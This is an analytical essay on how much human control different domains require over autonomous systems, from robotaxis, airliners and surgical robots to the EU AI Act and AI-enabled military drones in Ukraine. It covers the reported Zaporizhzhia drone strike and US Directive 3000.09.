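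The broadest promise came from Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control" and did not mention military operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Human involvement could mean choosing each target or signing an order the day before.

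The obvious reason to keep a person in control of nuclear launch is the severity of the consequences. A country with nuclear submarines at sea can still retaliate after it has been hit, so it gains much less from an instant response than a ship with a missile seconds away. This weakens the case for automating launch to save time, even though a president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. A launch on a false alarm would also start the war it was meant to deter. In November 1979, a training scenario got into live US warning computers and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Officers were able to dismiss it because they could check it against independent information from radar and satellite stations. A president who relied on a single AI-generated picture of the attack would still have full control over the decision, but would have no good way to notice such a mistake.

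### Road vehicles

Regulators allow far more autonomy on the road. Most use the levels published by SAE International, an engineering body, which run from 0 to 5 according to how much of the driving a person still has to do. Up to level 2, a person drives or supervises constantly, even if the car steers and brakes. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when it signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped city in ordinary weather, and can stop itself safely if something fails. A level 5 car would drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

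Many countries apply UN Regulation 157 to level 3 cars on motorways. It normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop by itself. Germany has allowed level 4 vehicles since 2021, provided that a "technical supervisor" can switch them off remotely. The supervisor also approves unusual manoeuvres that a stuck vehicle proposes, so a German robotaxi may have a human in the loop for only a few actions.

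In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy cars without drivers, and it can suspend or withdraw the permit. The DMV announced a full revision of its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the revision does not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

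The revised rules still set requirements for people, including those outside the car. Someone who drives the vehicle remotely needs a permit, while someone who only assists it remotely needs an ordinary driving licence. The department had at first proposed requiring a permit for remote assistants too, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

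Heavy trucks caused a longer dispute. California's rules used to exclude vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), while companies ran autonomous trucks in Texas. In 2023 the state legislature passed a bill to require a trained person in every autonomous heavy truck, which the Teamsters union backed on grounds of safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Insurance Journal, 2026), but the department's exclusion still kept driverless heavy trucks off the road until the department lifted it in the April 2026 revision. Texas and Arizona already had testing and deployment rules by then, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

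In California, a manufacturer of self-driving trucks must now test them with a safety driver on board, then without a driver, before applying to deploy them. Trucking Dive reports that manufacturers must complete 500,000 miles in each test phase and provide a "safety case", a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. Lighter vehicles need 50,000 miles per phase. Trucks need more testing because a loaded truck does much more damage than a car.

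Even a million miles is weak evidence about deaths. If a truck fleet drives that far without killing anyone, then by the rule of 3/*n* we can be 95 per cent confident only that its death rate is below 300 per 100 million miles. The American road death rate is a little over 1 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at the same confidence, that its rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09. The mileage requirement can catch a bad system but can't show that a system is safer than a human driver, so the department has to rely for that on the safety case and on what companies report after deployment.

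Regulators accept this partly because streets, though crowded, have lanes, signals and rules, and other drivers rarely try to fool the car. A car in difficulty can usually pull over, which also gives a remote assistant time to help. Consent is a weaker justification because pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to be exposed to robotaxis.

### Aircraft

US airline rules require at least two pilots, however capable the autopilot, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces this through the airline's operating certificate. But on some commercial flights in aircraft with nine or fewer passenger seats, the FAA lets an approved autopilot replace the second pilot.

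Manufacturers have also asked for smaller crews on large aircraft. Under "extended minimum crew operations", one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. "Single-pilot operations" would use one pilot throughout. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas and published the conclusions in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. They were concerned about how the aircraft would detect that a lone pilot had fallen ill or asleep, how the pilot would manage without a colleague to cross-check their actions, and how well the resting pilot could respond just after waking.

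Most of those concerns are about people. The second pilot is there at least partly to catch the first pilot's errors and to take over if the first pilot collapses, so a better autopilot alone would not remove the reason for having two pilots. The agency has turned to cockpit technology that could make two-pilot flight safer.

For small drones, US rules from 2016 require the remote pilot to keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed a general rule, called Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. The drones would follow their routes automatically. Instead of a traditional pilot, an operations supervisor would be responsible for all of a company's flights, and a flight coordinator would monitor particular flights and intervene if necessary. This would put a human on the loop for several aircraft at once. A drone crash usually does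 less harm than an airliner crash because nobody is aboard, and most of the remaining danger is to people on the ground and in other aircraft, who have not consented to the risk. The proposal therefore limited where the drones could fly and required them to keep clear of other traffic.

### Surgery

US surgical robots are mostly instruments that a surgeon moves. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched the databases of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They found 49 and graded each on a five-level scale:

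| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Follows or steadies the surgeon's movements | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon specifies | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an operation without a person | 0 |

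At level 3, the surgeon approves the plan (in the loop) and supervises the robot as it cuts (on the loop). No general US rule requires the surgeon to approve every movement. The requirement for a surgeon comes from the FDA, which clears each device for a stated use that has so far assumed a surgeon, and from state medical boards, which decide who may practise medicine.

The five features would seem to permit more autonomy than this, since a patient can consent, nobody in the operating theatre is trying to deceive the robot, and the surgeon usually has time to look at a plan. Part of the explanation is that soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves. A robot that mills bone for a new joint can follow a plan made from a scan because bone keeps its shape. The approval process probably limits autonomy too. Most of the 49 robots reached the market because their makers showed them to be substantially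 equivalent to an existing device, which is easier for a machine that a surgeon controls in the usual way.

Research robots have operated with more autonomy than those on the market. In 2025 Kim and colleagues reported in *SRT-H* that their robot completed a key stage of gallbladder removal without human help in all eight trials on pig organs outside the body. With only eight trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The organs also did not bleed as a living patient's would.

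### Police robots

The San Francisco case is unusual because the city rejected lethal robots that would have had a human in the loop. At first, in November 2022, its Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and officers had no adequate alternative. The board had to decide because a 2021 California law requires police to get approval from elected local officials for military-style equipment. The department's robots were remote-controlled and used mainly for bomb disposal, and the police said they might fit one with explosives. An officer would have steered it, and only a few senior officers could have authorised the killing.

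After protests, the board reversed itself a week later. It prohibited lethal use for the time being and sent the matter back to a committee. Dallas police had already used a remote-controlled robot to kill in 2016, detonating explosives near a gunman who had shot dead five officers.

The robot in Dallas arguably spared officers a very dangerous assault. But police in the United States may generally use deadly force only against someone who threatens death or serious injury, whereas a soldier may attack an enemy combatant who is threatening nobody at that moment. A robot also removes much of the danger to the officer, which is a common reason for shooting. Unless the suspect is about to hurt somebody else, officers behind a robot can often wait or negotiate. The suspect and the neighbours haven't consented to the robot's use, and the setting is as crowded as the ones that make military robots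 hard to trust. These are good reasons to restrict lethal police robots even when a human approves the use of force.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different route, with one oversight rule for many domains. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, border control, employment and essential services. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

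- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

A human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if they have the knowledge and the means to step in, so the machine does not have to wait for approval.

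The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The benefit of the second check depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 0.25 per cent. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the rate stays at 5 per cent. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the two-person check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match can do the most damage.

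Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. National authorities will then enforce the duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

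The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU lawmakers reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. The exemption depends on how the AI is used, so an army could use tracking software without meeting the human oversight requirements in Article 14, but a police force using the same software for a high-risk purpose would have to meet them. Cars and civil aircraft are also largely outside Article 14, because the Act leaves them to their own safety legislation.

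### Whether safety data remove the person

Civilian regulators sometimes stop requiring a human role as evidence accumulates. Many large airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Manufacturers automated much of the engineer's work, smaller jets built up a record with two pilots, and in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two were enough for the new generation of aircraft. EASA's study of flying with one pilot during cruise shows that the process can also stall when the evidence does not support a further reduction.

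Much of the best evidence on the safety of driverless cars came after regulators had allowed them to operate without a safety driver. In August 2023, California let Waymo, a robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, later compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. Safety drivers would have biased this comparison by preventing some of the crashes. Regulators therefore had to permit driverless cars on weaker evidence and be ready to reverse their decisions. California did this in October 2023, when it suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the street.

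Learning this way requires an outside regulator that knows how far the vehicles have travelled, receives crash reports and can take vehicles off the road. Each error must also be small enough for the regulator to tolerate. Nuclear launch fails that last condition, and nobody could run a trial period for automated retaliation.

Conventional war does not meet most of the other conditions. A crash in San Francisco leaves witnesses, a police report and an insurance claim. After an air strike, investigators may be unable to reach the site, the two sides may disagree about whether the dead were civilians, and the force that fired usually holds the only record of what the software recommended. US forces are poorly placed to study even their own conduct. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes an inspector general's review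 which found that the Pentagon's platform for managing data on civilian harm had lost its funding, and that staff had left or moved to other work. At the same congressional hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the military has limited ability to tell whether AI contributed to the wrongful targeting of civilians.

Better records would help, and the Senate committee's bill would require the military to keep data on how its systems select targets and to create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An error rate can't be calculated from failures alone, but the targeting records might show how often the systems worked as intended. The bill would also require tests against "adaptive adversaries", which is the right kind of test for a weapon. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office in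 charge of those tests by two-thirds.

Even complete records of a weapon's performance would go out of date faster than a robotaxi's, because an enemy adapts to the weapon, while traffic in San Francisco next year will probably resemble traffic this year. An armed force also authorises its own use of the weapon, so no counterpart of the California department can withdraw permission when the results are bad. Missile defence at sea is perhaps the closest military equivalent to a civilian domain, because its radar tracks can be replayed.

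The table gives the human role in each domain as of November 2026, with the main reason for it.

| Domain | Required human role | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch, United States | President decides and officers carry out the order; the rule on AI is policy without enforcement | Catastrophic, irreversible harm and no possible trial record |
| Car at SAE level 2 | Driver supervises constantly | The car cannot reliably handle everything it meets on the road |
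| Car or heavy truck with a California driverless permit | Nobody on board; remote drivers need a permit and remote assistants a driving licence | No enemy, a fairly structured setting and a vehicle that can stop safely |
| US airliner | Two pilots | Many lives at stake, no safe stop in flight, and pilots who check and can replace each other |
| Small US drone under the 2016 rules | Pilot keeps it in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver | People below and in other aircraft have not consented |
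| US surgical robot | Surgeon controls it, or sets or approves its task and supervises | Irreversible harm and soft tissue that changes shape, though the patient consents |
| Police robot, San Francisco | No lethal use under the December 2022 decision, even by remote control | No consent, crowded settings and less danger to officers |
| Remote biometric identification, EU | Two people separately confirm each match, with some exceptions, from December 2027 | A false match can cost someone their liberty, and people in the crowd have not consented |

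## What the rule demands of the weapon, the radio link and the operator

A rule on human control of weapons has to specify what the person controls. Under per-strike approval, a person approves each attack on each target. Under a veto rule, the machine announces an attack and carries it out unless someone stops it within a set time. Under type approval, the machine may attack any target of an approved kind, such as enemy radars, within a stated area and period. Under planning approval, commanders approve a mission before launch and nobody makes a decision after that.

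A human is in the loop only if the rule requires approval for each strike, and on the loop if the rule provides a veto. If the rule requires approval only of the weapon type or at the planning stage, the machine operates without human control once it is active, unless someone adds a way to stop it.

| Form of rule | What the operator must know | What the machine must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
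| Per-strike approval | What the object is, who and what is near it now, and what the weapon will do to them | Attack without a current approval, or apply the approval to a different object |
| Veto | That an attack is coming, what the target is and how long is left to stop it | Attack before the time runs out, or start the countdown if nobody has received the warning |
| Type approval | What else might match the target profile, and who may enter the area during the period | Leave the area, outlast the period, attack outside the profile or exceed a set number of attacks |
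| Planning approval | That the target exists, where it is and what will be around it when the weapon arrives | Attack anything the plan did not name |

The choice between per-strike approval and a veto matters most when the radio link or the operator fails. If a jammer blocks the operator's message under per-strike approval, the machine holds its fire and the army loses a target. Under a veto rule, the same jammer lets the attack go ahead, even if the operator has tried to stop it. A sleeping operator has the same effect as the jammer under each rule. Engineers can make the countdown wait until the operator's console confirms that it received the warning, but this doesn't prove anyone is looking at the console.

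Under type approval, the operator has to estimate what the weapon will come across, because the error rate alone isn't enough to judge the risk. Suppose 200 civilian lorries pass through the area while the weapon is active, and its software mistakes one lorry in 500 for a missile launcher. If the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one lorry is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent. Halving the period, and with it the number of lorries, cuts the chance to about 18 per cent.

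Approving a strike during planning needs no radio link, but it depends on a forecast of conditions at the target. A bridge will still be where the planners found it, but they cannot know whether a bus will be crossing it when the missile arrives an hour later.

### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, argue that most proposals go wrong because they apply one formula to every weapon. They find the Dutch government's approach, which places human control in a "wider loop" at the planning stage, too permissive. It can work when commanders already know the target exists and can map it, but not when the weapon searches for targets that nobody identified in advance. Requiring human approval for every strike would be too strict, because it would outlaw systems that defend against incoming rockets and shells,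 such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, even though hardly anyone has disputed that these systems are lawful.

Some proponents of human control want it to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, keep somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. A person would normally choose the target, but states could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules that depend on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. For example, if a weapon only defends an inhabited site or vehicle against incoming projectiles, supervision with a veto may be enough. If it attacks people or crewed vehicles in a desert or on the high seas, with no civilians present, a person must at least approve the target, so that someone can check for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming all make a weapon harder to predict,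 so they are reasons for stricter control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject full autonomy unless the limits on area and time are tight enough to trace every targeting decision to a person. They would accept a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks in one specific line among themselves, because the person who launched the salvo chose that line. They would reject a missile that searches a "kill box", an area drawn by the operator, for anything that looks like a tank. The British Brimstone missile could originally work only in this autonomous way. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that a person could guide with a laser.

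Amoroso and Tamburrini take the Brimstone case as evidence that even the armed forces doubted autonomous attack. The case shows only that they doubted it in Afghanistan, where fighters and civilians were hard to tell apart, but this fits the wider argument that human control should vary with how a weapon is used.

The exception for defensive weapons is the weak part of the proposal. Automatic interceptors along a hostile border would be defensive but could still start a war. The rules can also conflict, since a swarm of interceptors with learned target recognition is defensive but hard to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini want exceptions for specific types and models of weapon, but diplomats would have to negotiate these while engineers rewrote the software every few weeks. Their general approach is still better than a single formula, but the exceptions probably need to depend on features that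 change slowly, such as whether the weapon is fixed in place and whether it can attack people.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out two more general conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, *tracing*, requires that, for whatever the system does, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. The "system" here includes the people who work with the machine.

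Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a gun beside an empty clinic, and patients return while the drone is in the air. The commander would want to call off the attack. If an operator sees the patients and turns the drone away, the system has tracked the commander's reasons. If the drone would attack anyway, the system fails the tracking condition, even though the commander approved the target.

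Tracing responsibility to one person can fail even when everyone involved is competent. The programmer may know that the software confuses ambulances with troop carriers in low light, but not that the army plans to use it at dusk. The commander may know when and where it will be used, but be unaware of the fault. The operator sees a box around a vehicle, labeled "target". Each has only part of the knowledge that one person would need to be responsible for the attack.

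Approving each strike is therefore neither sufficient nor, in principle, necessary to meet these conditions. An unsupervised machine could satisfy tracking if it responded to every reason that mattered. No current weapon comes near that, because software that can recognise a vehicle can't take account of the reasons a commander might have for sparing it. The main difficulty with tracking is testing it. Engineers can test how a weapon responds to facts that ought to stop an attack, such as a white flag or a child near the target, but they can't test its response to reasons that nobody thought to list.

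### What engineers have to build

Per-strike approval needs a link that carries a usable picture to the operator and a decision back to the weapon, and that an enemy can't forge. If the video is two seconds old, a drone flying at 30 metres a second is 60 metres closer to its target than it appears, and a lorry driving at 15 metres a second has moved 30 metres. The approval should therefore apply to a particular vehicle, not to a spot on the screen, and should expire quickly. A circuit that keeps the warhead unarmed until it receives a coded signal can prevent an unapproved attack, but once the warhead is armed, only the guidance software prevents the drone from switching to another vehicle.

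Amoroso and Tamburrini want the display to give operators access to the information behind the machine's suggestion and the reasons for it. They concede that deep neural networks, the usual tool for recognising objects, mostly cannot provide such reasons, and conclude that weapons that do not give operators both the information and the reasons are incompatible with meaningful human control. That would rule out a large share of the recognition software now in use. A less demanding display could show the raw video beside the machine's label, with the age of the picture and the things the software most often mistakes for this target, though operators may still miss the errors.

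An abort command is useful only if it arrives in time. In April 1999 a NATO airman was steering a bomb by camera towards a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, when a passenger train came into view. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the airman had less than a second to react. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second, the video and the abort command together take one second to transmit, the operator takes another to react, and the drone needs a third to swerve clear. The drone covers 90 metres in that time, so the operator can't prevent harm to anyone who appears when it is closer than that. A rule that requires an abort button should state the last point at which the button must still work.

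Operators need to know where the software fails as well as how to fly. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to a day. That helps an army short of pilots, but it leaves little time for the training that Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for on the limits of autonomous targeting and the risk of automation bias.

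Records should show what the operator saw, what the software proposed and its confidence level, when the operator approved, which software version was running, and what the weapon hit. An exploding drone destroys any record it carries, so it has to transmit the data as it flies. Once the link fails, investigators have no record of what the drone did on its own.

### Twenty drones and two operators

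Suppose 20 drones are searching an area and each proposes a target every ten minutes, for a total of two proposals a minute. If each review takes one minute, the work takes all of two operators' time, leaving none for a break or a second look at a doubtful picture. Because proposals arrive at uneven intervals, a backlog from a busy spell may never clear.

More generally, *N* drones that each send a proposal every *T* minutes, with a review time of *r* minutes, need more than *Nr*/*T* operators. Queueing theory can be used to estimate how many more. If proposals arrive at random and review times vary around an average of one minute, then with three operators about 44 per cent of proposals have to wait, the average wait is 27 seconds, and one in six waits more than a minute. A fourth operator reduces the average wait to about five seconds. Waiting matters because a lorry at 50 kilometres an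 hour travels more than 800 metres in a minute.

Real proposals may also come in bursts. If all 20 drones find the same column of vehicles at once, three operators need seven minutes to review all the proposals, unless the software can detect that several drones are reporting the same lorry.

A commander with only two operators can fly fewer drones, set the software to propose fewer targets, or tell the operators to spend 30 seconds on each review. A hard-pressed unit will probably try shorter reviews first, because they nominally halve the workload without reducing the number of drones or proposed targets. Of the three options, though, shorter reviews can most easily turn approval into a formality.

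Ukraine has strong reasons to use fewer people, because Russia's forces greatly outnumber its own. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine carried out what CSIS describes as its first fully unmanned operation, using dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. This kept soldiers out of the line of fire, but people still had to operate the machines remotely. Under per-strike approval, this need for operators limits how many machines an army can use.

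### Missile defence and swarms

Some attacks leave too little time for a review of any length. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only from about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. A subsonic missile at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 93 seconds, and a supersonic one at 900 metres a second takes about 31. The crew needs part of that time to confirm the track and try longer-range interceptors. If the close-in gun opens fire at 2 kilometres, the subsonic missile is about 7 seconds from the ship and the supersonic one about 2.

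A person might be able to approve a long-range shot at a single subsonic missile, but not the gun's fire against several supersonic ones. The crew decides earlier, when it switches the gun to automatic. In effect, it approves a type of target, fast incoming objects around one ship, and a sailor can veto the gun's fire. A two-second veto gives little control, so people control the gun mainly by choosing when to turn the automatic mode on and off. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that people may be unable to follow some defensive functions, and suggest colouring objects on the display by how closely they resemble a known projectile. US policy exempts many such defences from its senior review.

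Some air defence is slower, and defenders who have minutes to act don't need an exception designed for attacks that leave only seconds. A propeller-driven Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour. Outlook India reports that in June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones that take over after an operator selects the Shahed and orders the attack.

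In a swarm, drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves. CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukraine had only run small experiments with swarms. A workable rule for swarms would distinguish between allocating targets and selecting them. If an operator approves five vehicles as targets, the drones may decide which of them attacks which vehicle, and change the plan when one is shot down. If they add a sixth vehicle, they have selected a target without human approval.

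Stopping a swarm is harder than stopping a single drone. If each of 20 drones has a 95 per cent chance of receiving an abort command, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Sending the command three times would nearly solve the problem if the failures were independent, but a jammer can block all three. It is safer to make each drone need a fresh signal before it attacks, so that a drone that receives no signal does not attack.

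### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second loses its radio link 300 metres, or ten seconds, from a vehicle that its operator has approved as a target. Its designers can program it to continue to that vehicle, abort, or choose another target.

If the drone continues its attack after losing the radio link, the operator has still selected the target but can no longer call off the attack. If it aborts, nobody is at risk from an attack the operator can't see, but the enemy learns that a jammer with a range of 300 metres will protect any vehicle. The drone must also disarm itself and come down somewhere. The machine replaces the person in target selection only if it chooses another target. A human-in-the-loop rule must forbid this, but it can let the choice between continuing and aborting depend on the setting, since aborting makes more sense near houses.

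Continuing to the same vehicle is difficult. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second can travel 150 metres in ten seconds. It may pass through smoke beside another of the same model, and the drone may emerge locked on to the wrong one, having accidentally selected another target. The software should abort when it can no longer match the vehicle reliably, rather than switch to the nearest lookalike.

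Better software makes this gap longer. CSIS found that the range at which Ukrainian drones could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 30 metres a second, a drone that locks on and loses its link 1 kilometre from the target flies alone for about 33 seconds, and at 2 kilometres for about 67. A family can walk out of a building in a minute, so a rule that allows drones to continue without a link should also limit for how long.

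### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jammers routinely cut the link between drones and their operators by flooding the frequencies the drones use. They are most effective close to the target, where defenders can place them and where a low-flying drone often loses its line of sight to the operator.

Terminal guidance was the main answer. CSIS reported that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a hit would take five to ten drones on average at the old rates and fewer than two at the new ones. Kirichenko (2025), in an article for the US Army War College, gave a smaller improvement, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent.

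The two sources report similar results but different starting points, which may depend on the pilots' skill and the strength of the jamming. Neither estimate seems precise. CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. It described the gain as three to four times, although its own ranges imply anything from three and a half to eight. A strike could also count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A success rate doesn't show how often a drone hit something its operator had not chosen.

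Even so, the figures weaken the claim that jamming forces armies to remove people from target selection. Ukraine got most of the available improvement while operators still picked the targets. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote in June that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. If four strikes in five already succeed, a drone that selects its own targets can't raise the success rate by much.

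Full autonomy has other attractions, though. Terminal guidance works only if the radio link lasts until the drone is within a kilometre or two of the target, and jammers may cut it sooner. Operators also need protection, because both armies hunt them. Russia's response includes an AI version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone with a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026), it has a camera and a computer but no antenna, and it navigates, searches for a target and attacks by itself. Because there is no link for jammers to cut, its own side cannot call it back.

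Armies can also avoid radio jamming without giving up human control. Both sides fly small drones that trail a thin glass fibre back to the operator, and Euromaidan Press reports that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but radio jammers can't disrupt the video and commands it carries. For targets within the cable's length, jamming is a weak reason to drop per-strike approval.

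### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an AI system had chosen the drone's final target.

Some of the physical evidence is solid. The paper's reporters saw two Russian drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. They photographed the computers inside, and the American chip company Nvidia confirmed that these were its Jetson Orin model, which costs a few hundred dollars.

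Other findings come from Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators, and outsiders have to take their word for them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site, relays their account that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The investigators also said that the computer was unencrypted, so they could read its contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone.

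The investigators inferred from this evidence that people had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The lack of an antenna and radio signals is good evidence that nobody was flying it by radio at the end, but it doesn't show that the drone chose a target, since a drone can follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates. *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, is the fullest retelling of the investigation and gives the reply that a drone on a programmed route would not need an Nvidia chip. But it might need one to compare the ground with its stored pictures. The inference therefore rests mainly on the targeting code, which independent experts have not publicly examined. Russia has not confirmed that the drone selected its own target.

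Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting. Her claim covers only civilians killed by Russian drones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the CSIS finding in March 2025 that people still made all of Ukraine's engagement decisions. Ukraine has also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said no civilians died in those tests.

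Even if every inference is right, the case is less clear-cut than the headlines suggested, because people chose the petrol station. If the software only decided which part of the station to hit, the operators had selected the target, and the software worked much like a missile that aims for a ship's engine room. If it would have attacked any propane tank it saw on the way, it was selecting targets from a category, which makes the system an autonomous weapon under the US and ICRC definitions.

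The drone also missed the target it had chosen. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Human approval of the target would not have prevented that. A pilot with a live video feed might have steered over the building, or might have crashed too. The operators were already putting civilians in danger by sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, whether a person or a machine picked the tank.

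Ukrainians have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If this works, a drone will reach the city and fail to find its target. What the software does then is not publicly known, and without an antenna on the drone, nobody can stop it by radio.

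## What the armed forces' own rules require

The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite some news reports that it does. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023, sets out an approval procedure instead. If an American company had built the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and its software really could pick targets from a category, three senior officials would have had to approve the drone before full development, and a slightly different group of three before troops received it.

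The revision clarified the procedure, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits. It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart and creating a working group to advise the reviewers. Human Rights Watch called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes mines, unarmed robots, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. A fibre-optic attack drone would probably count as hand-steered if a pilot flies it all the way to the target.

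Cyber weapons are also exempt. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive covers only weapon systems, which seems to exclude most decision-support software. Software that draws up target lists for crewed aircraft could therefore be used without a review under these rules.

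Every covered weapon must meet some basic requirements, even if it needs no senior review. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. Its display must make clear which actions the machine will take and which the operator must take. Operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and lawyers must check that it complies with the law of war.

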